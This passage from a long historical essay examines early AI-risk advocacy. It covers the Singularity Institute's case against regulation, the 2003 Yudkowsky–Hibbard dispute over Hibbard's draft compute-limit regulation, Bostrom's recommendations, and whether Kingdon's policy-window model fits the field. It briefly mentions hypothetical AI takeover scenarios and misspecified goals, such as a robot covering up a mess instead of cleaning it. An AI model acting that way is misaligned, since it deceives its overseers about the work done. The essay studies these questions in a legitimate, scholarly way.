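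The advocates also had hardly any proposal to push through. Joy's relinquishment was the boldest idea in circulation, but Peterson described a halt to nanotechnology as "unilateral disarmament" in her testimony, and Kurzweil wanted to give up only a few narrow and especially dangerous lines of work. Friendly AI was a theory of design that no agency could have adopted as it stood. Sherman was a worried congressman with a convenient bill, but without a worked-out measure he could ask people to do little more than think about the matter.

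These objections are strong, but they rest partly on judging the size of the opportunity by the size of the result. Most windows close before anyone uses them, so a small result might mean only that nobody offered a better proposal. The rejection of the 5% amendment suggests that Congress was willing to order a study but not to guarantee money. It would certainly not have restricted AI research in a bill meant to speed up technology.

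In 2003 there was arguably a real policy window for nanotechnology, and a modest, specific request about AI, such as a study of how to keep self-improving programs under control, might well have got through the House committee that spring. A panel of scientists and engineers would then have had to take the request seriously, and in 2006 such a panel would probably have set it aside too, since very few AI researchers were saying the problem was real.

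## Why the Singularity Institute did not ask for legislation

In June 2001, nearly two years before the nanotechnology hearing, the Singularity Institute published its reasons for not asking Congress for legislation in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky puts minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment, Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research, and a plus sign beside what he calls selective support. That April, he had told the *Wired* journalist McCullagh that there was a good chance the government would interfere and spoil the Singularity.

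Yudkowsky thought people reason poorly about risks to human survival because they badly want an option with no risk. Suppose one policy has a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk of extinction and a 5% chance of leaving none, while another is certain to leave a 20% risk. The first carries an overall risk of 85.5%, but it may feel better because it offers some hope of escaping the risk entirely.

His case for developing AI without delay rested on two claims about timing. The first was that AI should come before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI would help people manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make AI safer. The second was that faster computers make an AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. With enough computing power, somebody who barely understood intelligence might produce an AI by trial and error. If both claims are right, a law that mainly slows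 AI research does harm even when everyone obeys it.

### The case against regulation and relinquishment

Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. Congress or a committee would replace their judgement with whatever rule its members found plausible. The assumption that the brightest researchers would be the most likely to solve the problem is probably the weakest premise in the chapter. Two months earlier, the two researchers McCullagh asked about the subject had brushed it aside, and they were presumably bright. Yudkowsky himself listed, as a separate factor, the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary, so he knew that able researchers might not be concerned about it.

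Yudkowsky had better grounds for doubting the rules themselves. Every proposal he had heard was for an unbreakable feature, usually modelled on the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people. He wanted an AI that could notice and correct mistakes in its own goals, including those its programmers had made. He expected legislators to see that ability as a loophole and close it, which would make the mistakes permanent.

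Compliance with a Friendliness law would also have been hard to verify, because an inspector could hardly check whether an AI's programmers had been honest with themselves about why they wanted it to hold certain values. By contrast, the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, and an inspector could check for that encryption fairly easily. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

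He also considered a review board of distinguished scientists. Such a board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but it would impose its ideas on all the others too. He thought the disruption would outweigh the benefit. That doesn't obviously follow, because a board that slowed nineteen good projects would still be worth having if it stopped a twentieth from killing everyone.

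Yudkowsky conceded that Congress might one day understand the theory very well, but he wanted to see that happen before making plans that relied on it. Until then he preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how well a project was doing.

He objected to Joy's use of "we" in discussing relinquishment. He argued that humanity had never been united enough to make such a decision, and that at most the United States and most other countries might ban AI. Computers would keep improving, putting AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, and finally a lone programmer in a basement. He suggested that anyone who thought the world could give up progress in computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

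Yudkowsky thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban, because it would drive projects into hiding, stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI, and leave whoever cared least about safety in the lead.

The nuclear comparison is a strong argument against hoping for a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one against delay, because treaties and pressure have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. Yudkowsky argued against delay with his claim about computing power, so the case against relinquishment depends heavily on whether waiting favours careless builders.

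### Benefits without a majority

Selective support means speeding up the technology one wants to see first. The institute did this by starting its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to adopt its ideas, and spreading the paper. According to Yudkowsky, the strategy's great attraction was that supporters didn't need "a threshold level of political power" before the first benefits arrived.

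Suppose 20 AI projects are equally likely to be the first to build a self-improving AI, and whichever is first decides what happens to everyone. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 50% if the winner ignored Friendliness and 10% if the winner took it seriously. A bill needs 218 votes in the House if all 435 members vote, and it must then get through the Senate and past the president.

| What the advocates achieve | Chance of disaster |
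|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| They persuade one project | 48% |
| They persuade five projects | 40% |
| They persuade 217 members of the House | 50% |
| They get a law that makes all 20 projects take Friendliness seriously | 10% |

Persuading one project immediately cuts the risk by two percentage points, while winning 217 votes for a bill does not reduce it at all. This argument is appealing to an organization that struggled to pay one salary.

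The threshold isn't a decisive argument against lobbying, though, because the law in the example is worth 40 points. An attempt to pass it with a one-in-twenty chance of success is worth two points on average, the same as persuading one project. Advocates should prefer Congress if the effort of persuading one project would give them better odds than that.

Legislators can also do useful things without winning a majority for an entire law. Sherman, for example, got his wording on nonhuman intelligence into the House bill by a voice vote in committee.

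Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on his other premise, that the law would be bad. If Congress enforced a mistaken theory of Friendliness, the law could push the risk above 50%, and a higher chance of passage would weaken the case for lobbying.

### When one careless project is enough

The example also assumes that only the first AI matters. Suppose instead that all 20 projects eventually build one, and that each careless project has a 50% chance of causing a disaster whatever the others do. For simplicity, careful projects carry no risk. If all 20 are careless, the chance of survival is about one in a million. Persuading five of them to be careful raises it only to about one in 33,000. With 19 persuaded the chance is 50%, and with all 20 it is 100%.

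Nearly all the benefit now comes from persuading the last few projects, which are likely to be the most resistant. Persuading researchers therefore has a threshold after all, much higher than a bare majority of the House. A law has an advantage here because it also applies to people who disagree with it, if somebody can enforce it.

Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty in 2001. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of an AI, so a project that skipped it would normally gain little. But if computing power became so plentiful that trial and error worked as well as careful design, a project that skipped Friendliness would finish first. In that case, he thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. If each project has a 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously, the chance that all of them do is about 60% for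 ten projects and 0.6% for a hundred.

His solution was to make the first Friendly AI powerful enough to protect people from later AIs. He imagined it acting as a kind of operating system for the solar system, unobtrusive until somebody tried to create a dangerous mind. Nobody would then have to persuade every AI project. But this plan also has a threshold, since it protects no one until the Friendly AI is finished.

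Yudkowsky dealt with these thresholds more openly in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter for the book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- **Unanimous** strategies fail if even one person or small group refuses. He put relinquishment here and thought such strategies impossible.
- **Majoritarian** strategies need most of a large existing group, such as a legislature or a country's voters. He thought these sometimes work, given decades of effort and some luck.
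- **Local** strategies need enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

He said that raising $100 million is hard but still vastly easier than bringing about global political change. The institute was far short of that sum, since Thiel's matching offer had brought in about $200,000.

Yudkowsky argued that the strategy that would work depended on how AI develops. If no single AI can do catastrophic damage and good AIs can restrain bad ones, it is enough for most AIs to be Friendly. For that case he suggested two laws, one requiring researchers to report publicly how they would make their AIs Friendly and one penalizing researchers whose AIs caused damage. If the first AI to pass some critical level of intelligence determines the outcome, a local strategy can succeed, but somebody has to get it right on the first attempt. His example of a first mover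 was humans, who got slightly ahead of the other apes and ended up with all the technology.

He thought sudden jumps in intelligence were more likely than slow progress and prepared for them. If they didn't happen, he expected that he could switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly and that the technical work would still be useful. But a plan designed for slow progress would fail completely if progress were sudden.

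This hedge is flawed because, by his own account, majoritarian strategies take decades, and advocates who wait to find out whether AI is developing gradually will have lost some of that time. To keep that option open, someone would have had to start building political support early, even if the institute did other work.

### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked the institute's position on two mailing lists on 9 May 2003, two days after the House passed the nanotechnology bill. He mentioned that members of one list, Yudkowsky's SL4, had been discussing the testimony to Sherman's committee, and he took their reaction as a sign that researchers would resist regulation. So people close to the institute knew that Congress was interested in machine intelligence while the Senate still had six months to amend the bill.

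Hibbard's main concern was power. The most capable AIs, he wrote, would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop machine. The owners would give these AIs their own values, which meant profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. Individual researchers might mean well, but rich organizations would hire them or buy or take their ideas. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could force these organizations to protect everyone's interests, much as earlier movements had won rules on pollution and dangerous products. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development.

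Yudkowsky replied within a day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger was of someone doing it by accident. If nobody yet knew how to give an AI any values reliably, people who fought over which values it should have were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required:

1. AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
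2. An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI.
3. AIs improve gradually and together, so there is no sudden leap and no decisive first AI.
4. Giving an AI a particular morality is easy.
5. Government employees can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. Officials can understand the choices that matter, and the conflict of interest over those choices is more important than differences in the designers' competence.

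Yudkowsky rejected all six. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

The list usefully turns a political quarrel into questions of fact, but regulation doesn't need all six assumptions to hold. A limit on computing power can work even if no official can read a design. In the same message Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people who didn't understand intelligence might use them to produce an AI by brute force. So on his view, a limit on large computers would have reduced one of the main dangers, if anyone could have enforced it.

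Yudkowsky's remark about guidelines also weakens the case for selective support. If a project is safe only when its researchers understand Friendliness deeply, adopting the institute's guidelines without that understanding makes it no safer. He said he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even with their wholehearted cooperation. The expected gains from persuading one project after another may therefore have been mostly imaginary.

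Goertzel, who was also on the list, thought the real division was between people who expected a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence, and people who expected a gradual rise. He expected something in between. Hibbard took up the point on 26 May. He thought real machine intelligence was decades away and that the singularity would come years or decades after that. This would give a frightened public plenty of time to demand action, and he thought the only question was whether politicians would prohibit AI or regulate it.

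He answered the worry about outlaw projects by pointing out that they would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could draw on a federal budget of $2.3 trillion. He put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 100%. But he conceded that regulation would be counter-productive while nothing approached real intelligence, so in 2003 the institute's chief critic on this point didn't want restrictions on AI research either.

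### Hibbard's draft regulation

That same day, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said every supporter had so far failed the challenge.

Hibbard wrote a draft three days later, after warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. It applied to any machine that learns and can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second, and his guess for *N* was 10<sup>15</sup>. Such a machine could initially learn to pursue only human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would first train a program to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and its output would serve as the machine's reward.

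The stricter of his two versions allowed only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop such machines. Ordinary uses of learning programs could get exemptions after an inspection. The looser version also allowed licensed private projects, with inspectors working inside the design teams.

Enforcement would start with chips, because few factories can make them. Any chip faster than about 10<sup>11</sup> or 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one problem and would shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Police could recruit informers, since ambitious projects employ many people and some of them quarrel. Treaties would ban military use of the most powerful learning machines, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

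Hibbard listed what could go wrong. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStations, quantum computers might make enormous power available to anyone with $100 million, or Goertzel's new project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second.

The limit on computing power meets the first half of Yudkowsky's challenge fairly well. An inspector can count chips, and the restriction would have been little burden in 2003, because Hibbard's example of a huge computing facility ran at 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, a twenty-fifth of the limit. But the limit would have needed frequent revision. A supercomputer passed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 2008, and a single advanced chip can now exceed that speed on the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems rely on.

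Hibbard's happiness rule is much weaker. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that a machine trained to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. Designers could follow the rule exactly and still cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. A better draft might have kept the inspections and treaties and dropped the attempt to write a machine's values into law.

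The argument ended up being about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote in a message of 29 May that democracy doesn't make anyone infallible and that Congress is dangerous because it can't understand how little it knows. Hibbard later posted an excerpt on his website as evidence of the institute's contempt for the democratic process, which reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Yudkowsky had a point about Congress, but private researchers can also fail to see how little they know, and voters can't remove them. The institute also had an interest in avoiding legislation, because it hoped to build a self-improving AI and a law would have restricted that project. As a tax-exempt charity, it could do only a limited amount of lobbying under US law. Still, Yudkowsky had explained his reasons in detail long before there was a bill to discuss, which suggests they were more than an excuse.

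The institute kept to this position for years. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. They gave this as a reason for making Friendly AI the institute's primary approach, though they also wanted research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race.

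Others have since criticized the choice. *The problem of graceful deference* suggests that people working on the danger put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build such an AI, partly because they deferred to Yudkowsky. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* goes further, arguing that the arguments available at the time were already good enough to reject the institute's plan. Hibbard's messages give that view some support, since he raised the problem of political power in 2003. But he proposed regulation at some later date, so even if the institute had agreed with him, it would have had little to ask of Congress that year.

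### Bostrom's recommendations

Bostrom did make policy recommendations in his 2002 paper, and most of them need a government to carry them out.

| Recommendation | Who could act on it |
|---|---|
| Study existential risks and make the public aware of them | Researchers, funders and writers |
| Create an international framework to share the cost and responsibility of reducing the risks | Governments acting together |
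| Stay ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that insists on developing a catastrophic technology | A powerful state or coalition |
| Speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones | Research funders and governments |
| Pay for measures against particular risks, such as tracking asteroids and preventing pandemics | Legislatures and public agencies |
| Maximize the chance of avoiding existential disaster | Anyone acting for humanity as a whole |

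His case for military force was about nanotechnology. He imagined that self-copying machines able to destroy the biosphere were easy to build, that no defence was ready, and that most countries would accept regulation and monitoring. If one country refused and all persuasion failed, he thought others would be justified in attacking it before it had used any violence. He wanted people to discuss this in advance because democracies find it hard to act without public support.

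Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed about the limits of bans. Bostrom pointed out that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since minor cheating does little damage, but that a single breach could be fatal with self-copying machines. He called for influencing the order in which technologies arrive, which he named differential technological development. This is close to selective support but broader, because Bostrom also wanted to slow down dangerous technologies.

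He was vague about who should do all this. He noted that what "we" can affect depends on how we define "we". He made some specific requests, including more money for asteroid tracking and a public watchdog that could commission reviews of hazardous physics experiments, but named no official or committee to receive them. Legislators could have voted for several of the paper's proposals, but none of these would have controlled AI.

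### An advocate who fears the policy window

Kingdon assumed that an entrepreneur wants the government to act and waits for an opportunity. Yudkowsky thought the opportunity was dangerous. If a frightening accident made AI an urgent public issue, Kingdon's entrepreneur would quickly bring the government a proposal, but Yudkowsky expected public panic to produce unworkable rules. He also thought misinformation had a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time.

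Kingdon recognized that interest groups put much of their effort into blocking proposals. The Singularity Institute doesn't fit that description well, since there was no bill to regulate AI for it to block. It wanted AI projects and donors to act, and for most purposes it hoped the government would not interfere.

The institute's objection to legislation depended on its beliefs about how suddenly AI would improve and how well officials could judge it. Yudkowsky eventually asked governments to intervene, in the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. In its first decade, however, the institute's own standards for success did not require Congress to act on AI. Using Kingdon's model to explain its progress therefore requires counting decisions by researchers and donors instead of laws.

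Bostrom's aims fit the model more easily, since he wanted governments to act on several risks. But Kingdon's entrepreneurs also take their proposals to people with the authority to adopt them, and Bostrom mostly took his to fellow futurists and academics.

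## Problems, solutions and windows in a research field

If decisions by researchers and donors replace laws in Kingdon's model, his three streams also need counterparts in a research field.

In a research field, the problem stream corresponds to how researchers come to think they ought to work on something. Kingdon distinguished a condition, which people put up with, from a problem, which they believe somebody should do something about. An AI researcher in 2000 could easily have agreed that a very capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, and still have seen no work to do.

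Disasters often turn conditions into problems. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* describes Thomas Birkland's research on "focusing events", such as oil spills and nuclear accidents, which are harmful, unexpected and fairly rare. They particularly help weak groups, who no longer have to persuade the news media that their subject matters. The AI risk advocates were a weak group with no such event to point to, and the disaster they feared would have left no survivors to learn from it.

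The counterpart to the policy stream is the development of workable research programmes. A programme is workable if a doctoral student can make progress on one of its questions in a few years and other people can tell whether the answer is right.

In a discipline, the politics stream corresponds to how confident members feel, how much money they have, and who runs the main departments and societies. Around 2000 the mood in AI was cautious. Companies and governments had cut their spending on AI in the late 1980s after researchers promised too much, and many people in the field preferred to say they worked on machine learning or some other specialty. But a discipline has no equivalent of an election, because no event replaces the leading AI researchers all at once on a date known in advance.

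### Whether the streams are separate

DeLeo and colleagues list six assumptions that the framework takes from the garbage can model, and say that scholars pay most attention to the independence of the streams. As Mucciaroni explains this assumption, problems get better or worse because of events in the world, specialists develop proposals at their own pace, and politics follows elections and budgets. A pressing problem, a finished proposal and willing politicians therefore coincide largely by luck, and an entrepreneur can join them only when they do.

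At the Singularity Institute, the problem and the proposal came from the same person, Yudkowsky, who described the danger, designed Friendly AI as the remedy, and argued for both. The Atkinses supplied the money. Only the mood of AI researchers was independent of them, since the institute had little effect on it in its early years.

Evidence from governments is mixed. In the Texas school study, the same people defined problems and promoted solutions. But Mucciaroni also reports a 2003 study by McLendon of how three American states came to consider decentralizing higher education. From 61 interviews, McLendon found a "surprising degree of independence" among the streams, and that the solution predated the problem people eventually applied it to.

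In *Framing the Problem*, Knaggård (2013) defends Kingdon, arguing that he never claimed the streams were completely independent. On this view, the separation is a tool of analysis, and one person can act in two streams as long as scholars keep the two roles apart. Knaggård uses the term "knowledge broker" for someone who persuades policymakers that a condition is a problem without recommending a particular policy. Knaggård's example is Swedish and international climate policy between 1975 and 2007, in which some people deliberately avoided tying the problem to a remedy. The meteorologist Bert Bolin was an especially influential broker because of his strong connections to Sweden's Social Democratic government.

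Bostrom came close to the broker's role in 2002, when he described the danger from AI without proposing a measure to control it, but he lacked Bolin's access to ministers. Yudkowsky was both a broker and an entrepreneur, so a sceptic could easily suspect that he had described the problem to suit his solution.

Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, want to separate the people as well as the roles. They assign each stream its own kind of group: communities of experts define problems, groups devoted to particular policy tools supply solutions, and coalitions of advocates fight the political battles. The early institute had too few people to fill even one of these groups properly.

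With Knaggård's defence, we can still use Kingdon's vocabulary for the institute, but we lose much of his explanation. If one person can produce both the problem and the proposal, the two are always ready together, and the timing depends entirely on the third stream. The model then reduces to the claim that the advocates made progress when AI researchers became more receptive, which may be true but can be stated without the three streams.

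### Which came first, the AI or the danger

Kingdon's entrepreneurs often have a favourite solution before they have a problem for it. Cairney and Jones call this "solutions chasing problems". In *How Solutions Chase Problems*, Béland and Howlett use the term "instrument constituency" for a group that promotes one kind of solution whatever the problem. They say the evidence that such groups exist is limited.

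The AI risk advocates are known for describing a danger that nobody knew how to prevent, which seems to be the opposite approach, but the institute grew out of a plan to build the dangerous technology itself. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out the technology, staff and money needed to create an AI smarter than people. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message sent to a mailing list on 1 January, gave a target date of 2010 if work began soon. Its table of contents includes a long section on blocking patents and an even longer one on what to do if nanotechnology came first, but no section title mentions making the AI safe.

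In the plan, AI was the solution to the danger of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He estimated that at the current pace there was an even chance of nanotechnology by about 2010, while AI would take until about 2020, so he wanted to speed up AI enough for it to arrive first. He wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," about the kind of Singularity people got.

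Yudkowsky attached the same solution to other problems too, much as an instrument constituency would. A superintelligence would end the roughly 150,000 deaths that occur worldwide each day. More immediately, simple AI tools would make software cheaper to write and debug. Companies would pay for the tools, and their money would create an AI industry that would develop the parts of a self-improving AI. He described this as killing three birds with one stone, because it would also protect the computer industry from economic trouble.

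The document also contains evidence that he started from a problem and then looked for a remedy. He compared several ways of surviving nanotechnology, including space stations where part of humanity could live and "uploading", or copying human minds into computers. He rejected uploading as the main plan because he thought it was about 40 years away and hard to speed up. He also wrote that he had been living with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was 11, well before he published his first design for an AI in 1998.

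But he said that he had made the technical timeline by starting with a self-improving AI and working backwards. He also wanted a superhuman intelligence for its own sake. He thought humanity would win by creating an AI, whereas doing so before nanotechnology arrived would keep it from losing. It is unclear whether the problem or the solution came first in the case of nanotechnology, but the solution clearly came first in the case of the danger from AI itself.

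The notes that Yudkowsky added after the institute's founding support this reading. He wrote that much of the plan had become obsolete because a self-improving AI might need fewer resources than he had thought. A private team could design it, so the institute might not need to create an industry first and did not plan to develop the AI as open-source software. All these changes were meant to reach the same goal more easily. In January 2001, Yudkowsky listed the next steps as tax-exempt status, a more detailed design, money, engineers and the start of work. The list is short and may leave things out, and the institute's stated purpose already called for a "Friendly" AI.

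The danger eventually led him to reverse some of his views, including his view of computing power. In the plan, he suggested designing a "brute-force" AI in advance, which would use the enormous computing power provided by nanotechnology to make up for its lack of intelligence. He called this the most effective single strategy if nanotechnology came first. By June 2001 he regarded abundant computing power as one of the main dangers.

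Experts in government often add new reasons for an old proposal. Mucciaroni's example is American tax reform, which Treasury experts first recommended to make income tax fairer. Politicians later took it up because the tax code was also complicated and inefficient. Closing tax loopholes could plausibly help with all these problems. Friendly AI, however, was supposed to prevent a danger that came from building a superhuman AI, so anyone who accepted the danger could reply, as Joy did, that people should stop building such machines. To defend Friendly AI as the solution, its advocates had to add that somebody else would build a superhuman AI anyway.

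The institute's official purpose gradually shifted from the solution to the problem. According to Timelines, in 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology. From 2013 its main purpose was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and building such an intelligence became something to do "as necessary". Yudkowsky eventually called for governments to stop the development of powerful AI. By then he had given up his original solution but was still working on the problem. An entrepreneur devoted mainly to a solution would be unlikely to do this.

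### How Friendly AI looked to researchers

To survive, an idea must be technically feasible, fit dominant values, and face tolerable future constraints, according to a summary of Kingdon's conditions in a training guide from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Researchers in the early 2000s probably judged Friendly AI by similar conditions.

**Technical feasibility.** Friendly AI needed a self-improving program, and none existed. In January 2001 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he thought he knew how to build one on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had lowered his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Another member, Samantha Atkins, asked for the project plan, the evidence and preferably some peer review. He answered that he had not yet written a detailed design, and that she could send his argument about computing power to a journal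 herself if she thought it was good. People on the list liked the idea, so a computer science department is unlikely to have been easier to satisfy.

AI researchers around 2000 valued working programs, measurable improvement on a definite task, and mathematical proof. After the disappointments of the 1980s, they distrusted large promises. Yudkowsky offered a sweeping theory of minds and did not much respect their methods. He thought academic AI was still crippled by ideas from an era of tiny computers, and that only one program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, had been a real attempt at an artificial mind. He suggested looking for talent among cognitive scientists and programmers instead, and wasn't sure that telling academic AI researchers about the project would be "worth the controversy".

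**Future constraints.** Money was not a serious obstacle, since Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to begin, with $300,000 available to keep two developers working for three years. Researchers would have had more reason to worry about their careers. A young academic had to consider how a hiring committee would view several years spent on a machine nobody could build, and an established one might have feared that talk of extinction would frighten the public and the agencies that paid for AI research. Yudkowsky shared some of the worry about public reaction. In the plan, he hoped politicians would not notice the project and was prepared to move it to Australia if they did.

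Friendly AI therefore failed the first two conditions and did poorly on part of the third. This is consistent with its reception, but Zuckerman and Lederberg's account of neglected problems predicts the same reception without Kingdon's model.

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington published a paper at the main American AI conference about how to stop software agents from causing harm. Their agents would obey instructions such as to leave certain files undisturbed or to restore anything they had changed. Researchers could write and test such programs with the planning methods they already used. The proposal addressed the same worry as Friendly AI and met Kingdon's conditions much better, but it did not create a large field of research. Meeting the conditions evidently helps an idea survive but does not guarantee that many people will work on it.

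A later version did attract many researchers. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or the new company OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that was faster, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. They divided the subject into five problems and suggested experiments on each that a machine learning researcher could run.

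This paper met Kingdon's conditions almost completely: the experiments were feasible, the style was familiar, and working on them would not embarrass anyone. It is the best evidence in this history for his account of how ideas survive among specialists, but it is not conclusive. By 2016 the subject had more money and neural networks had improved enormously, so the earlier versions had not had the same chance. The new programme also had some connection to the old advocates. Timelines records that Amodei was on the first phone call in 2011 between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the institute, about its work.

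### What would make a scientific window real

*Policy Windows* quotes a comparison between Kingdon's idea and a space launch. If a mission misses its launch window, it has to wait until the alignment is right again. The comparison suggests three requirements for a window in a research field:

1. It opens for reasons outside the advocates' control.
2. It closes. After some date or event, the same proposal would fail or become much harder to get accepted.
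3. Someone could identify it before knowing the outcome, and say roughly when it would open or close.

The last requirement addresses Mucciaroni's complaint that the model as a whole cannot be proved wrong. Kingdon's politics stream includes whoever has power over the agenda, so by definition nothing could get onto the agenda while politics was unfavorable.

The Commons Library, a collection of guides for campaigners, notes that some windows open predictably. Research has many predictable occasions, such as grant deadlines and the yearly hiring season, but someone who misses one can often try again a year later, so a one-off decision is a better candidate for a window.

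| Candidate | Outside the advocates' control? | Closed? | Identifiable beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel's matching offer, 2005–06 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| James Martin's gift to Oxford, 2005 | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Sale of DeepMind, 2014 | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk's gift for AI safety research, 2015 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Deep learning results, 2012–16 | Mostly | No | Partly |

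Thiel's offer was a window with a closing date, but the advocates had helped to open it. He made the offer partly because Yudkowsky's work had impressed him.

Martin's gift is a much better case. Martin, a British writer and consultant who had become rich from the computer industry, gave Oxford about $100 million in 2005 for a new school to study the large problems of the twenty-first century. Bostrom was already a research fellow at the university and had a general theory of threats to human survival. The Future of Humanity Institute became one of the school's first institutes. A problem, a proposal and an organization with new money came together, much as they did when Ellwood approached the Nixon administration. The chance to be among the first institutes then passed, although the school later funded others.

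DeepMind's sale was a window inside a company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the London firm in 2010 to build general AI, and Google agreed to buy it in January 2014. The founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. They could insist on this before signing, but would have had much less bargaining power afterwards. Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and had taken the danger from AI seriously for years. However, the founders used the window themselves. Google never published the names of the board's members, so it is hard to say what the founders gained.

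After Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, the institute opened a funding programme in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July it announced about $7 million for 37 projects. For a computer scientist with a suitable idea, this was a real window, with a deadline and a published description of what the funders wanted. The earlier advocates had helped to open it. Tallinn had helped to found the institute, and Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* a few months before his gift.

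### The deep learning results

In October 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won a leading image recognition contest. Its neural network missed the right label in all five of its guesses for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the next best team. DeepMind then built a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, and in March 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many experts had expected such a win to take another decade.

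The advocates had some connection to these results. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Institute's 2010 Summit, and he became one of their first investors. But the institute played no part in the Toronto result, and neural networks would probably have improved at about the same time without DeepMind.

It is harder to say when the supposed window opened. Computer vision researchers saw at once that the 2012 contest was important, but it did not obviously create an opportunity for people worried about superintelligence. Musk's gift came more than two years later, and AlphaGo's victory more than a year after that. A historian who knows that interest in AI risk later grew could choose any of these dates as the opening.

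Nobody can name a closing date for the window in AI risk research. A researcher who ignored AI risk in 2013 could take it up in 2016, when there was more money and a clearer set of problems. A supporter of Kingdon might answer that some windows stay open for a long time. Birkland suggested that an event as large as the attacks of 11 September 2001 would keep windows open much longer than usual and affect many areas of policy. But a window with no foreseeable end gives an advocate no reason to hurry, and Kingdon's entrepreneur is important because someone has to act before the window closes.

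The institute also had no suitable proposal ready when machine learning began to advance quickly. Timelines lists four workshops it held on logic, probability and reflection between November 2012 and September 2013, and its announcement in April 2013 that it would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Few people who trained neural networks could use that work directly. According to Kingdon's theory, an entrepreneur with an unsuitable proposal should have missed the chance. Instead, other people had until 2016 to write a more suitable one, which reached a large audience.

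Mucciaroni offers a better way to describe the change. He argues that Kingdon's model handles temporary conditions better than beliefs that last for decades. Poverty, for instance, stayed off the American agenda for much of the twentieth century because people assumed that nothing could be done about it or that the poor were to blame. Most AI researchers in 2000 assumed that very capable machines were far away. The deep learning results weakened that belief, and the field did not return to it.

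Calling the whole period from 2012 to 2016 a window therefore stretches the concept. The term fits Oxford in 2005, the sale of DeepMind and the 2015 grants better, because in each case an identifiable organization had to decide within a limited time. Of the people who began organized advocacy around 2000, only Bostrom clearly used a window that he had not helped to open, and he got an institute at one university from it.

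## Whether the early work prepared the ground for later government action

Judging the advocates by what they had obtained before 2016 may be unfair to Kingdon's theory, because he expected good ideas to wait for adoption. Prepaid group practice had existed for decades before the Nixon administration took it up. Governments began to act on the dangers of advanced AI from 2023, so the papers, conferences and recruiting of the previous two decades may have been the slow early stage of an ordinary policy process. This is the best case for applying Kingdon's model to the people of 2000, because governments made the decisions it tries to explain, and no donor or university has to stand in for a legislature.

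### What softening up involves

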